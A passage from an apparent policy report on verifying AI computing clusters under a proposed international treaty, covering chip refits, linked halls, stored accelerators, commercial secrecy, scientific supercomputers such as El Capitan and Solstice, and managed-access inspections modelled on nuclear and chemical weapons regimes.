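An operator can also take a site past a threshold without building anything. At 16-bit precision, a hall with 60,000 H100s is below the American threshold of 10^20 operations per second. If the operator replaces every chip with one 2.3 times as fast, such as NVIDIA's B200, the hall reaches 1.4 × 10^20.

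The electricity supply limits what a refit can achieve. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts and an H100 about 700, so without more power the hall could run only 42,000 B200s. These would reach about 9.5 × 10^19, just short of the threshold. A refit with Rubins on the same power would also stay below it, at 9.3 × 10^19, if officials counted 16-bit operations. If they measured total processing performance (TPP) instead, the Rubin refit would more than triple the hall's capacity and take it to twice the equivalent limit of 1.6 billion, making the hall a covered facility.

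Outsiders may notice if the operator adds power. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists used the size of a third substation to estimate its capacity at about 150 megawatts. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, though according to the Federation, the site's permits covered only 15.

A refit within the existing power supply is much harder to see. Epoch AI knew that Meta had refitted some of its older data centers in Ohio with 129,000 H100s, but attributed the chips to the wrong buildings. It corrected the error in April 2026 after hearing from an industry expert. This correction and the removal of another building that turned out not to be for AI lowered its projection for the whole Meta project from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1 million.

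Nuclear regulators already require notice of refits. Under the modified code, a state must report a significant change as soon as it decides to make it. A draft regulation from the UK government (2026) goes further for a "repurposed facility", which includes any facility whose design capacity has changed. The operator would have to declare the preliminary design when it decides to make the change, the final design at least 200 days before work starts, and the facility as built.

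A 200-day notice period would be a heavy burden for data centers, since NVIDIA releases new chips about once a year. Operators also routinely replace broken accelerators, which shouldn't each require a notice. A workable rule might require notice when an operator orders chips that would raise a hall's TPP by more than 10 percent or take it past a threshold. Smaller changes could wait for the next regular declaration. The 10 percent limit would have to apply to the total change since the last declaration, or an operator could nearly double a hall's capacity in eight steps of 9 percent without giving notice.

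### New cables between old halls

Joining two neighboring halls of this size with a fast link would also take them over the threshold, and it can be quicker than a refit. If the ducts between them already exist, technicians could install the link within days without changing the outside of either building.

Fordow is a close parallel. In January 2023, inspectors discovered that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges there. Iran had added no buildings or machines, but the plant could now produce highly enriched uranium in a way Iran had not declared. In a report quoted by the Crisis Group, the IAEA objected that Iran had made a "substantial change in the design information" without informing it in advance. The inspectors discovered the change because they were already visiting the plant.

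A treaty body would be in the same position only if it had listed both halls before anyone connected them, which is another reason to set the minimum for listing a building well below the main threshold. The operator could then give five days' notice of any new link between listed halls, as states do for late additions under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

An operator might also disconnect the halls shortly before a reporting date and reconnect them afterward. A treaty could address this with a rule like the one for Schedule 2 chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a site must be declared if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years, even if it no longer does. Two halls that had formed a covered cluster would then still count as one for three years after the operator removed the link.

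### Chips without power, in storage or on the way out

In late July 2026, four buildings at Abilene had roofs but no confirmed operations. Some may have held chips by then, since Oracle had delivered two of them to its customer by September 10. Peak capacity depends on what is installed, so officials should count accelerators from the day they are in their racks, even if the power is off.

It is still useful to know how many chips are running. In November 2009 the IAEA reported that Iran was feeding uranium into 3,936 centrifuges at Natanz and had installed another 4,756. The first number showed what the plant was producing, and the second showed how quickly production could grow. A data center's declaration could also give the number of chips running and the number installed but not yet running.

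MIRI's draft would cover chips still in crates, but the American texts would not, because they require a network. A warehouse with 60,000 H100s can't train a model, but the owner could move the chips into an empty hall. At Abilene, a building with 50,000 chips was fully running about three months after the first deliveries. A state with a large stock and a finished hall could therefore create a covered cluster well within the American proposal's six-month horizon. The treaty should require states to report stored accelerators by type, number and location, without treating the warehouse as a working cluster. Inspectors could seal the containers to avoid recounting the chips at every visit.

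Accelerators keep their value and are easy to move, unlike the equipment in a closed chemical plant, which usually stays where it is or becomes scrap. The refit described above would leave the operator with 60,000 used H100s, in 7,500 servers, which a buyer could assemble into a new cluster as large as the old one. A closure or refit notice should therefore state where the old chips went, and the buyer's declaration should match it. If the owner destroyed the chips, inspectors would need to witness the destruction or see the remains.

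Inspectors would also need to visit the building a final time after a cluster is decommissioned. In September 2009, IAEA inspectors visited a uranium laboratory at Esfahan and confirmed that Iran had decommissioned it. At a data hall, inspectors would check that the racks were gone. If the power supply and cooling remained, the site could stay on the list as an empty hall, since new racks could be installed within months.

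### Commercial secrecy and plans that change

Companies have good reasons to dislike early declarations. A developer that reveals its plans may have to pay more for land, and a competitor could learn how much capacity a rival will have in two years. AI companies' deals to rent capacity are often secret even after a site opens.

In the United States, permits and tax agreements already make much of a project's outline public. The treaty body mainly needs the location, the planned power and an approximate capacity, and can wait for the customer's name and the chip model until the equipment arrives. It could accept capacity in broad ranges, as the OPCW does for Schedule 3 production. For more sensitive plans, it could follow an IAEA procedure that lets inspectors examine design documents on the state's own premises and mark them as seen, without taking copies.

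The American proposal included a promise to treat companies' answers as confidential business information. A treaty body would find it harder to make the same promise, because some of its staff would come from rival states. Governments might more readily agree to give early notice of a site's location than of its capacity.

A separate objection is that plans change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. OpenAI dropped its expansion at Abilene after the campus was well under way. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected 4.2 million H100-equivalents for the Shackelford County site, where nothing was running, and by July it had reduced this to 3.6 million. If such changes counted as false declarations, companies would wait as long as possible before telling their governments anything.

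The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by requiring separate declarations of anticipated and actual activity. A company that expected to make 50 tonnes of phosgene and made only 10 has broken no rule. The modified nuclear code also allows for uncertainty, because it starts with a preliminary design and lets the state and the IAEA agree on a later date for missing details.

But lenient treatment of changed plans could encourage false entries. A state might declare ten projects it did not intend to build, either to waste inspectors' time on empty fields or to claim a larger share if the treaty later limited each country's capacity. To discourage this, early entries should give a state no right to build and should lapse if no work begins within a set time. For a project that has stopped halfway, like the second phase of Fairwater, the seven quarterly confirmations in the American proposal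 are a reasonable model. The company would report every three months that nothing had changed, and inspectors could check a recent satellite image to see whether cranes had returned.

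## Scientific supercomputers and national laboratories

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, runs the simulations that the United States uses to certify its aging nuclear weapons, according to HotHardware's *AMD And HPE Unveil El Capitan, World’s Most Powerful Supercomputer*. It has more than 44,000 accelerators on a fast network, much like an AI cluster. In a simulation, each chip calculates what happens in one region of a warhead or the atmosphere, then exchanges results with the chips that handle neighboring regions. Chips training an AI model also have to exchange results, so both kinds of machine need fast links. A treaty that counts accelerators will therefore cover scientific supercomputers too, unless its drafters exempt them.

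The main technical difference is precision. A weather forecast may take thousands of steps, each starting from the results of the last, so small rounding errors can grow. Scientists do most of this work with 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. A 16-bit number is accurate to about three, which is usually enough for AI. Chip designers have to divide the silicon between the two kinds of arithmetic:

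| Chip | 64-bit, trillions of operations per second | 16-bit, trillions of operations per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300A (El Capitan) | 123 | 981 | 8 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 121 |

AMD designed the MI300A for supercomputers. It is nearly twice as fast as the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic and almost exactly as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so a chip that is good for simulation can be just as good for training.

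### Linpack and the TOP500 list

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993, with a new edition every June and November. The ranking depends on a test called High Performance Linpack, in which a machine solves n linear equations with n unknowns, using 64-bit numbers. This takes about 2n³/3 operations, so the score is

operations per second = 2n³ ÷ (3 × running time).

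El Capitan's first ranked run, in 2024, took 6,306 seconds and scored 1.742 × 10^18, according to the technical notes in *El Capitan*. That implies about 25 million equations and 1.1 × 10^22 operations. (MIRI's draft treaty would put a training run of that size under supervision.)

A second test, HPL-MxP, is closer to AI work. The machine solves the same kind of problem as in Linpack but does most of the arithmetic at lower precision, then corrects the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. The score is calculated using the same number of operations as Linpack, so a machine with fast low-precision arithmetic scores higher. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists El Capitan at 1.8 exaflops (1.8 × 10^18 operations per second) on Linpack and 16.7 exaflops on HPL-MxP.

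Neither score could serve as the capacity figure in a declaration. Linpack measures a kind of arithmetic that AI hardly uses, and it can rank machines in the wrong order. China's LineShine, the current leader, scores 21 percent higher than El Capitan on Linpack but is less than half as fast on HPL-MxP. HPL-MxP measures achieved speed, which depends on how well the operator has tuned the software. El Capitan's HPL-MxP score is only 38 percent of its 16-bit peak.

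Operators also don't have to take part in the TOP500 list. xAI's Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100s, has a 64-bit peak of about 6.7 exaflops, more than twice LineShine's 2.7, yet no xAI machine is in the top ten. Only 27 machines were new to the November 2026 list, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the list's organizers see this as a sign that new hardware is going into AI clusters.

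Chinese supercomputers have been disappearing from the TOP500 list for years. In June 2025 the number fell from 63 to 46, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains Top Spot*. By November 2026 it was down to 18, against 163 American machines, according to 新华网's *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首* (2026), a report from China's state news agency. The list omits some Chinese machines, so the decline doesn't show that China has stopped building them. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) mentions several unlisted Chinese systems of about one exaflop. The Next Platform (2025) reports that China's national laboratories and a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois decline to submit results, even if they run the test privately. LineShine was unlisted until it appeared in first place in June 2026. A treaty body could use the list to check declarations from countries that take part, but a machine's absence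 from the list would not show that it doesn't exist.

### El Capitan and its successors in AI terms

LLNL's *Reference Systems*, the laboratory's own description of its machines, gives El Capitan 44,544 MI300A chips. With AMD's specifications, its peak is

- 44,544 × 0.981 × 10^15 ≈ 4.4 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits
- 44,544 × 1.961 × 10^15 ≈ 8.7 × 10^19 at 8 bits.

El Capitan exceeds the American threshold of 10^20 operations per second only if officials use its 8-bit figure with sparsity, 1.7 × 10^20, which the 2024 proposal would have ruled out. MIRI's draft would clearly cover the machine, whose total processing performance (TPP) equals that of about 44,000 H100s, some 2,800 times the limit.

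Even the official chip count needs checking. The same page lists 11,520 nodes with four accelerators each, which would make 46,080, but its totals for memory and processor cores fit the lower official count. Using the higher count would raise the 8-bit peak to 9.0 × 10^19, still below the threshold. For a slightly larger machine, a discrepancy like this could determine whether the state had to declare it.

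The next table gives the same figures for two European machines and two that the US Department of Energy has announced. JUPITER is at a research center in Jülich, Germany, and Isambard-AI is at the University of Bristol in England. Both use NVIDIA's GH200, which combines an H100-type accelerator with an ordinary processor. The times are calculated assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed.

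| Machine | Accelerators | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | Time to 10^26 operations | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44,544 | 4.4 × 10^19 | 8.7 × 10^19 | 26 days | Running |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 4.7 × 10^19 | 49 days | Running |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 5.4 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 215 days | Running |
| Equinox | 10,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 5.0 × 10^19 | 46 days | Planned |
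| Solstice | 100,000 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 5.0 × 10^20 | 5 days | Planned |

Equinox and Solstice are for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, and will use NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The companies originally expected Equinox in the first half of 2026, but the laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both as still being planned. Solstice is the only machine in the table that would exceed the American threshold without sparsity.

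Companies advertise much higher figures. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy’s Largest AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that the two Argonne machines will together provide 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". That is 20 quadrillion operations per second for each of their 110,000 chips, which matches Blackwell's 4-bit speed with sparsity. At 16 bits without sparsity, the total is 275 exaflops, an eighth of the claim. Isambard-AI's advertised 21 exaflops matches its 8-bit speed with sparsity and is four times its 16-bit peak without sparsity.

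*AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported in November that Lux, a new Department of Energy machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had gone live. Lux uses AMD's MI355X chips and entered the TOP500 at number 14, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). Its rank allows a rough estimate of its size. The machine in twelfth place scored 343 petaflops, so Lux scored no more than that. If Lux reached 65 percent of its 64-bit peak, as El Capitan does, it used at most about 6,700 chips, with a 16-bit peak of 1.7 × 10^19 operations per second. This estimate would be too low if the operators ran the test on only part of the machine.

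LineShine raises a different problem, because it has no accelerators at all. Its builders could not buy American ones under US export controls, so they used 45,360 general-purpose processors of Chinese design. If a treaty counted only accelerators, the fastest supercomputer on the list would have a capacity of zero. The TPP formula works for any processor, however, and LineShine's 64-bit peak alone gives

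2.736 million trillion operations per second × 64 bits ≈ 175 million,

or 11,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty could cover such machines by adding up the TPP of every processor, but it would then need a separate way to leave out data centers full of ordinary servers.

### Declaring science machines like any others

The simplest rule would give scientific machines no exemption. With a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, this would burden researchers little, since the only machine in the table that would have to be declared is Solstice, which doesn't exist yet. With MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the rule would cover a large share of university computing centers. Livermore's Matrix, a modest machine, has 112 H100s, seven times that limit.

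A declaration would reveal few of a weapons laboratory's secrets, which are in its software and data. Livermore already publishes El Capitan's chip count, memory and network type on the web. Some governments hide the machines themselves, however, and an intelligence agency would not want its rivals to know how much computing power its codebreakers have. In return, the United States and China would each learn about the other's machines that are missing from the TOP500 list.

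Governments would have more reason to object to the monitoring that follows a declaration. Article VII of MIRI's draft provides for continuous checks on chip use at every covered cluster. The treaty body could station inspectors there, install cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a declared job at its own facility to see whether the results match. A university might tolerate such checks on a climate model, but a weapons laboratory could not hand over its software to be rerun.

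### Exemption by declared purpose

A treaty could instead exempt any cluster whose operator declares a purpose other than AI. This would greatly reduce inspections of scientific clusters, and most operators would be telling the truth, but AI is part of the purpose of many of the newest scientific machines. In November 2025 the US government started the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department has since announced grants to advance "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). It also says researchers will use Argonne National Laboratory's Solstice and Equinox supercomputers to train new frontier models for open science (*Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and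 Oracle*, 2025). Argonne could truthfully declare Solstice a scientific instrument and still train one of the world's largest models on it.

Older scientific supercomputers can also train large AI models. Switzerland's Alps, number ten on the TOP500, runs the national weather forecast. In 2025, Swiss researchers also used about 4,000 of its chips to train Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times what MIRI's draft would allow anyone to use. An exemption for weather-forecasting computers would have covered Alps despite this training run.

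Scientific supercomputers have been used to train AI models without any hardware changes. A laboratory that has already trained models can probably switch from simulation to training in hours or days, since it only has to load the software and data and clear other jobs. A team with no experience might need weeks or months to get good performance. Once set up for training, El Capitan could reach 10^24 operations in just over six hours, so inspectors who relied on a yearly statement of purpose would have little chance of catching a forbidden run.

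Exempting national laboratories by name would be no safer. The Department of Energy describes the Argonne partnership as a model for how government and industry can share investment and computing power. If a company kept part of a machine at an exempt laboratory for its own customers, the exemption would cover that part too.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a test of purpose, but uses it to decide what counts as a weapon. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A company that makes phosgene only for plastics therefore breaks no rule, but its state still has to declare the plant. Research has no general exemption either, and the convention lists research and development laboratories among the shared facilities that belong to a plant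 site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention excuses research from declaration only up to a set quantity. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals, those in Schedule 1, for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without being declared. An AI treaty could similarly exempt science clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents. This would exempt Livermore's Matrix but not Isambard-AI. That limit would suit a treaty aimed at runs of 10^26 operations, but not one aimed at runs of 10^24, which a cluster of about that size can complete in 12 days.

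### A lighter duty for 64-bit machines

Officials can check a machine's hardware more easily than its operator's intentions. A treaty could therefore set lighter requirements for machines built for 64-bit work, such as a yearly declaration and occasional visits instead of continuous monitoring. A machine might qualify if its peak 16-bit speed was no more than ten times its peak 64-bit speed. By the figures in the first table, El Capitan would qualify, but a machine with H100s or Rubins would not.

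The drafters would have to specify which 64-bit figure to use. Livermore's page lists Matrix at 3.8 petaflops for its 112 H100s, or 34 trillion operations per second each. That is NVIDIA's figure for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, and the chip is twice as fast at multiplying matrices. Using the figures for ordinary arithmetic raises the H100's ratio from 15 to 29 and that of El Capitan's chips from 8 to 16, so El Capitan would no longer qualify.

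More seriously, the ratio describes the balance of a chip, not its capacity. El Capitan would get the lighter duty even though it has the AI capacity of 44,000 H100s. JUPITER has about half that capacity and does similar scientific work, but it would get the full duty because its owners chose a different chip. The definition of a supercomputer in US export law wouldn't help, since it doesn't depend on whether a machine can train AI.

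The distinction will also become less useful as laboratories buy the same chips as AI companies. The NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, plans two supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Mission and Vision, that will use NVIDIA's Rubin chips (NNSA, 2026). With a ratio of 121, they would look like AI clusters to an official reading the specifications. The trend might partly reverse. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that NVIDIA plans a chip called Rubin HPC for 2028, with more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with 28,000 in the current Rubin. Those cores are useful for simulation, but they can also run AI models.

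Under Article VII of MIRI's draft, the treaty body would vary its checks according to how likely a site is to be used for AI, rather than apply a fixed ratio. Officials could consider the machine's chips, the jobs it has run, and whether the laboratory employs people who train large models. LineShine might get light checks and Solstice strict ones. This flexibility is useful because no single number separates the two kinds of machine. It also invites disputes, since American and Chinese officials may judge the same laboratory very differently, and each government would have an interest in arguing that its own machines were unlikely to be used for AI training.

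Article VII also lets the treaty body restrict the precision at which chips operate, to separate AI from other work. If El Capitan could use only 64-bit arithmetic, it would multiply matrices at about 5.5 × 10^18 operations per second, a sixteenth of its 8-bit speed. Running at half these speeds, the machine would need 14 months to reach 10^26 operations with 64-bit arithmetic, compared with 26 days with 8-bit. That is a strong restriction for a treaty concerned with the largest models, but the machine could still reach 10^24 operations in about four days. Under MIRI's own limit, the restriction would therefore slow a forbidden run without preventing it.

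A ban on low-precision arithmetic would slow some scientists' work considerably. Many now do parts of a simulation at 32 or 16 bits, and weather agencies have begun to use AI models for forecasting. On the newest chips, the ban could even slow 64-bit work by blocking a faster way to do it. The 64-bit circuits on NVIDIA's Rubin chip reach only 33 trillion operations per second, but the company's software can imitate 64-bit matrix multiplication at up to 200 trillion by splitting each number into low-precision pieces. The treaty body would also need a reliable way to disable the low-precision part of a chip, and a laboratory that controls its own machine might be able to restore it.

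### Limited access to classified sites

A government can't let foreign inspectors read software that simulates a warhead. For the countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, doing so might even violate that treaty, which forbids them to help others acquire nuclear weapons. But a site closed to inspectors is a good place for a government to train a forbidden model, especially if it wants the model for its armed forces.

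Article VII lets the treaty body take account of a site's sensitivity for national security, but it also requires operators to switch off chips when the available methods can't give enough assurance about their use. These provisions conflict in the case of El Capitan, which would have to shut down if the switch-off rule were read strictly but would go largely unchecked if the allowance for sensitive sites were read generously.

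The United States has obtained a complete exclusion before. Its version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol lets it deny inspectors access to activities and places of "direct national security significance". Other countries could accept this because the United States was already allowed to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors had little to find. An AI treaty would restrict the most powerful states too, and the same exclusion would keep inspectors out of some of the sites their rivals most want to check.

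The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a compromise called managed access for challenge inspections, even at military sites. The state requesting the inspection proposes a perimeter. The inspected state may propose a different one, and it negotiates the final perimeter with the inspectors. Within that perimeter, the inspected state may remove secret papers, cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a number of rooms that they pick at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

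For El Capitan, managed access could work well as a check on the number of chips, and it would reveal nothing about the weapons. The machine has 87 cabinets with 512 accelerators each. Inspectors could count the cabinets with every screen in the hall switched off, then choose ten for technicians to open. If the laboratory had secretly put faster chips in a quarter of the cabinets, there would be about a 95 percent chance that the ten included at least one of them.

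Inspectors on such a visit would also learn nothing about what the chips had been doing. A reactor vessel can hold traces of a nerve agent for a long time, which is one reason the Convention can allow a host up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them inside the perimeter. A laboratory could delete a model and its records in far less time and have a weapons simulation running when the inspectors came in.

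Measurements from outside the secure area would give inspectors some further assurance. A sealed electricity meter would show when the machine was busy, but probably not what it was running. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts when it runs the Linpack benchmark, close to its maximum of 34.8, and a training run might look similar. Inspectors could also confirm that no high-capacity cable leaves the building. Without one, the machine couldn't join a training run elsewhere or serve a finished model to many users, although staff could still carry the model out on a drive.

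Because these checks can't rule out secret training, a treaty could limit the amount of computing that each state may keep under managed access. The Convention offers a precedent, since it allows each state only one small facility for making Schedule 1 chemicals in quantity. A limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents would allow El Capitan but not a machine the size of Solstice. Chips with that capacity could still perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days, so a government willing to cheat could train a large model. However, it could not match what a million chips in open data centers could do if the treaty collapsed. When Los Alamos installed its Rubin chips, the United States would have to keep the combined total within the limit by opening one of the machines to full inspection or retiring old chips while inspectors watched.
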